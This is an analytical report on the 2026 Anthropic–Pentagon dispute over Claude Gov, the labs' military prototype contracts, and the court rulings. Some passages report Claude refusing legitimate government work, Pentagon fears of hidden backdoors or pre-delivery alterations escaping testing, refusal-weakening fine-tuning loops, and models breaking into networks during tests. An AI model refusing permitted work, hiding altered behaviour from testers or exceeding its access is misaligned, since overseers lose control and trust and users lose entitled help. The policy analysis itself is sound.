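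Thezvi wrote in the first days of March 2026 that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic's embedded engineers could monitor queries. This is very different from the court record, which is the better evidence because it rests on sworn declarations that the government had every reason to attack and did not rebut. The accounts may also differ because they served different purposes. Thezvi was answering OpenAI's suggestion that its own safety stack set its deal apart from Anthropic's, so he had reason to stress how much protection Claude Gov had, while Anthropic had to show in court how little control it kept. Both accounts could be partly true if engineers working alongside military users saw some queries that the company could not retrieve itself, but the court's findings describe no such arrangement.

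The looser government version of Anthropic's usage policy applies to Claude Gov. Of the three layers, only the usage policy forbids the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed, and it is binding only by contract.

### Access after delivery

Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands Claude to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The district court found that Anthropic cannot monitor or control the model after that. A newer version can be deployed only as a complete replacement, after the cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested it. The testers give the new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon then decides whether to use the model.

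Government customization therefore happens mainly between versions. Users report what the current model does badly, Anthropic trains a new one, and the Pentagon checks whether it is better.

The Pentagon first described the relationship differently. In the memorandum of March 2, 2026 that supported the supply-chain risk designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system). He feared that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during combat if the company felt that the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

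Ramasamy denied this in a court filing later that month. He wrote that Anthropic had never been able to make Claude stop working or shut off access, in a passage quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April, the company told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" of any kind, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government's record did not describe, even at a high level, any technical way for Anthropic to do what Michael feared. In August, the district court found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that a deployed model cannot drift because it is static.

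By then the government had switched to arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it, so that the model would follow the company's moral and policy judgments without the Pentagon's knowledge. The court answered that the Pentagon tests every version and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. The government also did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology it already used had found any tampering.

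This conclusion is limited to the evidence in one case. It does not prove that the tests would catch a well-hidden change, since testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that users might write. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so if hidden changes are a reason to distrust Claude, they are equally a reason to distrust the models that replaced it.

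The D.C. Circuit, considering the same technology, emphasized Claude's training. It wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two courts were partly answering different questions. The district court's finding concerns what Anthropic can do after delivery, while the appeals court was worried about restrictions already in the model when it arrives. An officer whose request is refused gets no answer whether the restriction was added before or after delivery. But the Pentagon can test for refusals that were trained in, and Anthropic can't add new ones that way in the middle of an operation.

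It is uncertain how often Claude Gov has refused legitimate military work. The D.C. Circuit's summary of the case did not identify which version of Claude had refused. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government repeatedly cited in the district court, came from the commercial version. Anthropic said under oath that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. That account deserves some skepticism because Anthropic is the supplier, but the government did not produce a complaint to contradict it.

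The courts also described updates differently. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, it wrote that the Pentagon "relies on Anthropic to provide regular updates" (quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). That is consistent with the district court's account if an update means a whole new model. The Pentagon depends on Anthropic for new models, and without them it would be left with an aging one while rivals' products improved. Anthropic therefore has some bargaining power over a period of months, but it can't use this to affect an operation already under way.

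### Two operations that Anthropic could not watch

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterward, an Anthropic employee asked a senior Palantir executive what part the platform had played in the raid, according to a Semafor report summarized in BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Anthropic couldn't look at any logs, so asking Palantir was one of its few ways to find out.

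The Pentagon's leaders took offense. One official told Axios that they would "reevaluate" companies that "jeopardize the operational success of our warfighters". In his March memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of its technology during active military operations, even though its contract with the Pentagon's main contractor clearly permitted that use. He later explained that he meant a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor, which he took as questioning whether the use was proper. The district court's order calls this the "Operation Incident" and names neither the operation nor the vendor, but the details match the reports about Venezuela and Palantir.

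Anthropic maintained that it had no objection to the raid. Amodei told the Pentagon so before the designation, and the government does not dispute that he did. He said publicly on February 26 that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Thezvi also wrote that Anthropic had no problem with the raid.

Both sides therefore agree that someone at Anthropic raised the matter, and Michael identified no attempt by the company to stop the use. The record does not show whether the executive asked if Claude was reliable enough for the task, if the use was legal or moral, or something else. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an "ongoing overseas military operation", presumably the same episode. It said the dispute left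 the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. That description is stronger than the district court's findings support, because the evidence before that court was of a comment followed by an assurance that Anthropic did not object.

In 2024, one of Anthropic's tests for granting an agency an exception was whether the agency was willing to engage in "ongoing dialogue." Two years later, the Pentagon cited a question from Anthropic as a reason to distrust the company. A commander can reasonably dislike a supplier's questions about a live or recent operation, particularly if the supplier might decline to provide the next model. But asking is close to the least a company can do to learn whether customers are following its terms.

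Michael also objected to a proposal to notify Anthropic of some uses in advance. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its red lines. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions other than through its usage policies.

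Anthropic could learn little about how the military used its product in the conflict with Iran, even though the product was probably in heavy use. Thezvi wrote in early March that Claude Gov was assisting the military there with no known problems. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic a vendor of "critical AI services" during "a significant ongoing military conflict". Fox News reported that the military confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. That statement did not identify which model helped with which strike, and Amodei could not have found this out from Anthropic's own systems.

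Anthropic therefore has to take the customer's word that it is obeying the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Suppose a military unit had connected Claude to a system that chose a target and fired without a person's approval. The monitor on Claude Gov might have given the prompts a high risk score, but Anthropic could not have seen the score. The company would have found out only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a journalist had told it.

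## The 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude Gov at the time. The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on contract documents it had obtained through a lawsuit. In those documents, the labs agree to adapt their models to military work and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy.

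### What the Pentagon announced and what it committed

CDAO (2025) announced the four agreements on July 14, but OpenAI's had begun a month earlier, on June 16. The day after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's deal, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, that more similar partnerships were coming.

Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the ceiling, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal procurement records. HigherGov lists the same amount for Anthropic and for AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company through which xAI probably signed. The AIQ Phase record doesn't mention xAI, but the Pentagon announced only four of these awards, and AIQ Phase's has the same ceiling as the others and the next contract number after Anthropic's.

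By the end of March 2026, the commitment to OpenAI had grown by one dollar, and the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Two million dollars is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The access the agreements brought was probably worth more to the labs than the money, since the Pentagon can move a successful prototype into production without holding another competition.

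In public, the Pentagon and OpenAI emphasized different parts of the work. The Pentagon's contract notice referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means administration and office systems). OpenAI put administration first, writing that the contract would help the Pentagon work out how AI could "transform its administrative operations", as quoted by The Washington Times. CDAO wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering a single prompt. It planned to use AI in warfighting and intelligence as well as in business systems.

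OpenAI also said it would offer governments custom models for national security on "a limited basis", according to The American Bazaar's *DOD partners with OpenAI for a $200 million frontier AI pilot project* (2025). So it had openly offered them well before the dispute over refusal rates, although the phrase doesn't specify how they would differ from its ordinary models.

### The records lawsuit

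The Intercept requested the Pentagon's records on the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for their release, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Pentagon released paperwork from the original agreements with all four labs and from later amendments, along with one contract document covering OpenAI's move onto classified networks in February 2026. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents on the other companies.

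The government heavily redacted many of the documents. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, the things a company has to supply, but the government blacked out their descriptions. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Corporate confidentiality protects the labs' commercial interests, and it could well cover a lab's method of adapting a model for the military.

Outsiders can therefore read much of the general language that all four labs accepted in 2025, but not the tasks the Pentagon added later, which are more likely to describe specific changes to a model. Unlike OpenAI's February 2026 document, the papers released on Google and xAI contain no section on oversight of the system. That may only be because the government had not yet released the two labs' later contracts.

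The quotations below are contract text selected by The Intercept. The Intercept has a motive to be hard on OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles, and it discloses the lawsuit in its reports. OpenAI and the Pentagon have denied that the document on refusal rates was the final contract, but they have not denied that it contains the words The Intercept quoted. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

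### Refining the models and sharing data

Under the agreements, the labs build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible applications include logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon had not decided on a specific product to buy, so much of the work is finding out where the models are useful.

The clearest commitment to customization is the language on "iterative refinement", whose examples include autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Refinement usually works as a loop, though the quoted wording doesn't specify a method. The customer supplies a benchmark, a set of tasks with a way to score the answers. The lab runs its model on the tasks and looks for weak spots. It then changes the model's instructions or tools, or fine-tunes the weights, and runs the test again.

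Such a loop can weaken refusals even if the contract never mentions them. Suppose a benchmark tests a model on summarizing 500 intercepted messages, and the model refuses 60 because they discuss explosives, which lowers its score. A lab trying to raise the score would train the model to answer, and might not check whether the training also made it more willing to help someone build a bomb.

Under an information-sharing clause in each agreement, the Pentagon may share material with the labs for this work, such as benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI. These are examples, so the list may not be complete. It doesn't mention live intelligence data or the prompts that military users type.

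Under the clause, the mission briefings are meant to inform the "development / release of technologies". That phrase is not limited to government versions, so a briefing could also influence a lab's commercial products. The quoted terms do not specify whether a lab may train on the datasets or how long it may keep them.

A model can reveal the data it was trained on. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that if a lab fine-tunes a model on critical military data, unapproved people may be able to extract some of that data just by studying the model's outputs. The risk is smaller if the fine-tuned model stays on a classified network, where only cleared users can prompt it, but it would be serious if the lab used the same weights for other customers.

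Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted to know whether the labs had handed over their weights. He told DefenseScoop that this would be "a big deal" because the government could then do much more than use the model. Anthropic replied that it does not share its weights. Any retraining of its models therefore had to take place at the lab. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions about the agreements.

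Anthropic was already adapting its models for the military through Claude Gov. The 2025 agreements required four competing labs to do this kind of work.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the labs' supposed limits. She said Anthropic and OpenAI were announcing red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". That phrase doesn't prove a contradiction, because an autonomous system can be a cargo drone or software that repairs a network by itself, and Anthropic's red line covered only lethal autonomous warfare. But the phrase doesn't exclude weapons either, so it doesn't support the labs' assurances.

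Goodfriend also said the labs and their staff were much more closely involved in military AI than outsiders had understood. The evidence for this claim is stronger, because the contracts give the labs a good deal of work besides supplying models.

### The labs as advisers

All four labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting AI and to brief it on how their models perform, what the models might be used for and where the technology is heading. Google is also to inform the Pentagon about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from each company take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to a simulated crisis. Some of the briefings are classified.

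None of this is customization, because it doesn't change a model, but it may affect what the Pentagon asks for next. For example, if a lab tells officials that its upcoming model will be good at planning cyber operations, they have a reason to ask for a version that does not refuse such work. The exchange will probably continue after the prototype agreements end. In early March 2026, OpenAI said that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff.

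The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of future models and to hold "threat ideation exercises", in which people think up ways a technology could go wrong or be misused. According to the contracts, the labs are suited to this because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming. Their forecasts are supposed to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". The reasoning is sensible, since a lab can examine its next model months before any customer can.

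Khlaaf called the claim about the labs' forecasting skill dubious. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such firms were fit to help design safeguards. She said that a company reporting on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, has similarly criticized suppliers' influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees technology they profit from.

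The labs' conflict of interest is a better reason to add independent tests than to drop their forecasts. The Pentagon should ask the labs about their next models, because only they have seen them. But it also needs other sources, and in 2025 it would not say how much checking it had done itself. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, an unnamed defense official said it would assess "opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and was following "risk management practices".

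Shanahan thought the official had missed an easy chance to promise that the Pentagon would work closely with the companies on testing. Khlaaf was harsher, saying that proper evaluation takes much longer than these contracts had allowed and that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. An agency can reasonably sign a prototype contract before it has finished testing, because the contract's purpose is to try out the technology. That justification weakens once people rely on the results, and the Pentagon now runs tools based on these prototypes on classified networks.

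Khlaaf cited Grok, xAI's model, as an example of what can go wrong. In 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". She attributed this to a change xAI had made to Grok's system instructions. The same thing could happen to military users of a service whose instructions the lab controls. It is much less likely with a copy that nobody can update until the Pentagon has tested a replacement.

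### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Modification P00003 of OpenAI's agreement contains the request for models that seldom refuse. It describes "Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", a phrase it does not explain. The Intercept counted two documents with such a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon say both are drafts.

A separate document, with OpenAI and government signatures dated February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The two sides therefore signed a modification with that number three weeks before they signed the classified agreement of February 27, though possibly not the text that The Intercept received.

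After the government's lawyer withdrew an initial confirmation of the released document, Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Under Secretary Emil Michael, suggested to The Intercept that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the records release and the real contract. He thought the document might be a draft, but was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised to explain fully how officials had come to clear and confirm it, but then stopped answering, according to The Intercept.

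OpenAI said that it "has never agreed" to such language, while the Pentagon denied only that the phrase is in any "active" contract. The Pentagon's statement, unlike OpenAI's, would be true even if the signed P00003 had contained the phrase and a later version had replaced it.

OpenAI's denial is fairly credible because the government has promised to release the correct document, which would expose a false statement. Agencies also make filing mistakes, and someone could easily have stored an early draft with the signed form. But the document isn't marked as a draft, and a government lawyer initially vouched for it. A mix-up is still more likely, though neither side has produced a document that proves it.

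OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording. The plan for special models also survived the negotiations in some form, since the heading on refining "Mission Models" reappears in the February 27 agreement. The final text may define these models differently, but removing three words from a contract doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more often. Anthropic announced that Claude Gov would "refuse less" with classified material, and OpenAI could do something similar without a clause requiring it.

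The phrase would have been hard to enforce anyway. As quoted, it contains no number, set of test prompts or list of subjects on which the model should comply. A more enforceable clause might have required the model to refuse no more than 2 percent of 1,000 agreed requests. Because "minimal" is undefined, the Pentagon could have complained about almost any refusal, and OpenAI could have replied that the remaining refusals were as few as safety allowed.

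The complete signed version of P00003, with the signature form, every attachment and a readable definition of "Mission Models", would settle what OpenAI agreed to. The drafts the two sides exchanged would show whether OpenAI struck out the phrase before February 6, as its account implies. A sworn statement from the official who handled the contract would be weaker evidence, though it could explain how the wrong document became public. The public procurement record lists changes to the agreement's dates and value but not its wording. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released a corrected document.

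Even the full contract would not reveal how often the models refuse. Only testing a Mission Model against the public ChatGPT could do that.

### The versions on GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff are more likely to use these companies' models through GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI on unclassified systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that more than 1.3 million personnel were using the portal by May 2026. ChatGPT and Grok became available on it around the end of August.

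CDAO treated this kind of general access as separate from the prototype work from the start. In its July 2025 announcement, it said staff could already use AI models through an Army chat service and data platforms such as Maven Smart System. It isn't clear whether the versions on GenAI.mil came out of the prototype agreements.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the new models on the portal as "government-tuned". The term doesn't specify what the tuning changed, and it is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's report from earlier in the year that OpenAI was supplying the portal with the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two reports, or the tuning may not have changed what the model refuses. If Google and xAI had loosened their models, as Albergotti also reported, two products on the same portal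 might respond differently to the same request.

One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API, the connection that lets other software call a model, and that the official could not build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. At home, with a paid Claude subscription, the same official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Other users may not face the same limits, because a Navy photograph from July shows the GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build AI agents.

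These gaps work as safeguards, intended or not, because a model that can't reach an inbox can't send a mistaken order from it. The Pentagon could remove this protection by adding features to the portal, without changing the models or renegotiating the labs' usage rules. The official who complained expected the Pentagon to add those features eventually.

People can pass on a model's mistakes without any such connection. Another official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official knows that the technology is "not perfect" and wants people to learn to use it. But Khlaaf warned in 2025 that small errors from routine office uses could build up and reach intelligence assessments or military decisions. A rule like this puts the model's output into everything the team produces.

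## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

In an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW [Department of War] contract through which AI services are procured". He also wrote that the Pentagon must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has since quoted the first instruction, and the D.C. Circuit has quoted the second.

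Both instructions concern written rules, so read literally, they would let a lab accept the clause and drop its usage policy but still supply a model trained to refuse some lawful requests. OpenAI reportedly did roughly this on GenAI.mil. The clause also gives a lab no contractual ground for objecting to a use it considers legal but dangerous. If the lab and the government disagree about what is legal, the government's lawyers will normally have decided the point before the lab hears of it.

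Anthropic had faced this demand before Hegseth made it general. In the fall of 2025, the company and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December 4 until March 4. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

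### From the ultimatum to the replacement of Claude

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

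Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted a directive for the Pentagon to designate the company and forbade anyone who does business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day.

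The formal designations followed on March 3, when Hegseth made two under different laws. Anthropic received notice the next day. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told all Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September, and to apply the ban to contractors. In May the Pentagon signed agreements for classified work with several other companies, and Vincent later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

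The government acted inconsistently during the dispute. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. It is also unclear whether the old contracts were canceled. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had canceled them, but the government later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

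### The objection to a supplier's veto

Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. Three days later he accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His objection has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If every software supplier added its own rules of war, a commander would also have to check several rulebooks before acting, and some might change whenever a contract came up for renewal.

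Michael objected that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If that is an accurate account of what the company proposed, his complaint was fair, because a ship's crew with forty seconds to stop incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval.

But "veto" is a poor description of the two restrictions themselves. Anthropic could not see a use happening and had no technical means of blocking it. The restrictions were terms that the Pentagon could read and decline before signing, and it had worked under them for about two years. In refusing, Amodei also conceded that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

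So the democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in leaving a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it is a much weaker reason to punish that supplier, which had offered to help the Pentagon leave. The argument would be stronger if the military had no substitute, because refusing the terms would then mean going without. Hegseth said in one meeting that he had many other vendors to choose from, yet in the same meeting he threatened to use a law reserved for things the country cannot do without.

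### Doubt about whether the software will work

The Pentagon also questioned whether it could depend on Anthropic. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. The government later narrowed this concern to Anthropic tampering with the software before delivery.

In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made a more plausible argument to the D.C. Circuit. She suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer can reasonably worry that a lab that forbids two uses this year might forbid four next year, after the military has built its planning systems around the lab's model. A contract can deal with part of the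 problem by fixing the restrictions for its duration, but it can't oblige the lab to renew on the same terms.

An "any lawful use" clause does little to remove the doubt, though, because it waives the lab's right to object but does not commit the lab to supplying a model that performs any particular task. The government came close to admitting this when it said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". The district court concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. If the Pentagon cannot trust a lab to keep its promises, the lab's agreement to the clause gives it little assurance. The Pentagon already tests each version for refusals before deployment, which addresses the worry far more directly.

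### Anthropic's case on weapons

As the D.C. Circuit described it, the weapons restriction concerns deployments in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for attack are met, and launches the strike. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to do this, given how grave a mistake would be. In a January 15 email, he wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He denied that the company was second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

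The government did not dispute in court that models like Claude can give answers that diverge from their makers' goals, or that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas summed up the Pentagon's remaining concern as "The model is unpredictable." That concern supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. If unpredictability is a reason to keep Claude out of a military network, it is at least as good a reason not to let Claude, or any similar model, fire weapons by itself.

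The argument still has gaps. Amodei's emails, as the district court described them, gave the Pentagon reasons for the restriction but no error rate, and no test result that would lift it. Whether a model is reliable enough also depends on the task and the alternatives. A model that misidentifies one target in a thousand would be intolerable in a crowded city, but against missiles approaching a ship it might do better than an exhausted crew. The Pentagon knows its weapons and tests each model before deployment, so it can fairly claim to be the better judge of whether a particular model suits a particular weapon. A ban tied to an agreed test would have suited Anthropic's reasoning better than a flat prohibition, because an argument based on the technology's current limits stops applying when the technology improves.

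The restriction also covers only one supplier. If present models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so are the models that replaced Claude, but a military can still build a weapon with one of those. Anthropic could keep its own product out of such a weapon, but it could not make the weapon less likely to exist unless other labs insisted on the same term.

### Anthropic's case on surveillance

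Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was the law. Amodei wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might, for example, lawfully acquire phone-location records, public social media posts and purchase histories for millions of people, but have too few analysts to use most of the data. A model could read all of it and write a profile of every person, including where they worship and whom they visit at night. Each step might be legal, in which case a clause permitting any lawful use would permit the whole program, while a ban on mass surveillance would stop it if the customer complied.

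Anthropic had a second, more technical worry, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better models or stricter instructions could fix that problem but not the gap in the law.

Congress should set these limits by statute, because a contract is a poor substitute. A contract binds one supplier, it lapses, its wording may be secret, and the people under surveillance cannot enforce it. The phrase "mass surveillance" is also hard to apply. An operation aimed at foreigners can collect data on thousands of Americans, and lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether that counts. These are good reasons to want legislation, but they don't show that the word "lawful" protects anyone in the meantime. On this narrower point, Anthropic has the stronger argument. Whether a company should set the limits until Congress acts is a separate question,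 on which Anthropic relied on its values as well as its expertise. It said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it.

### The August ruling

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. It allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce "supply chain risk", which Congress defined as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it.

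Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the designation under this law in March and set it aside on August 27. She held that the definition is about covert acts and hacking, and that it does not fit a company that openly insists on a contract term. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

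She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards that Congress and its own rules require. The secretary may designate a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must explain to congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to them. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation, and it came one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered that Anthropic be designated.

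Lin also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, partly because Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She further ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond first. A response might have mattered a good deal, because the main concern in the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have corrected.

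Lin ruled against the designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for Hegseth's order. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The disputed Pentagon contract was capped at $200 million, so the threat to Anthropic's other business was many times larger.

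Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon may still stop using Claude, choose another supplier, and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The September ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts on its work, and only the D.C. Circuit can review the decision. On September 25, a panel of that court upheld Anthropic's exclusion 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

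The 2018 definition resembles the older one but is wider. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it functions. The ruling depended on the word "manipulate", which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that can deny the Pentagon a function it wants. The judges accepted that the company does so with "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a site that covers AI disputes, quotes the main passages of the ruling.

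Anthropic had answered that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, a lab exercises control by training the model, even if it loses all access on delivery. At the May hearing, Katsas had said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

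This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, because a lab's influence over a military customer does come from the next model. Lin drew a different conclusion from the same facts, because the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to deploy it, so it can reject one that refuses too much. Both courts are right about the mechanism, since testing can keep the Pentagon from installing a bad version but can't provide a good one.

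The majority's reading is too broad. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that amounts to manipulating a product so as to deny a function, the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all do it, and the definition no longer distinguishes a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one. Exclusion would then depend almost entirely on the secretary's judgment. He must still find that it is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority applied that requirement generously. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

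Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. In the statute, the word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it, so she would have required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

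The statute's text partly supports each side. In the 2018 law, Congress used "any person" where the older law has "adversary", and "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert", which suggests that it wanted a broader power. But it kept the words about sabotage and malice, which would be almost superfluous if the law covered any deliberate change to a product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

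### Why the two courts disagreed

The different definitions explain much of the split. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower law, but the court held that they did not control a case under the newer one. The same facts can therefore bring a company under the newer law's definition without meeting the older one's.

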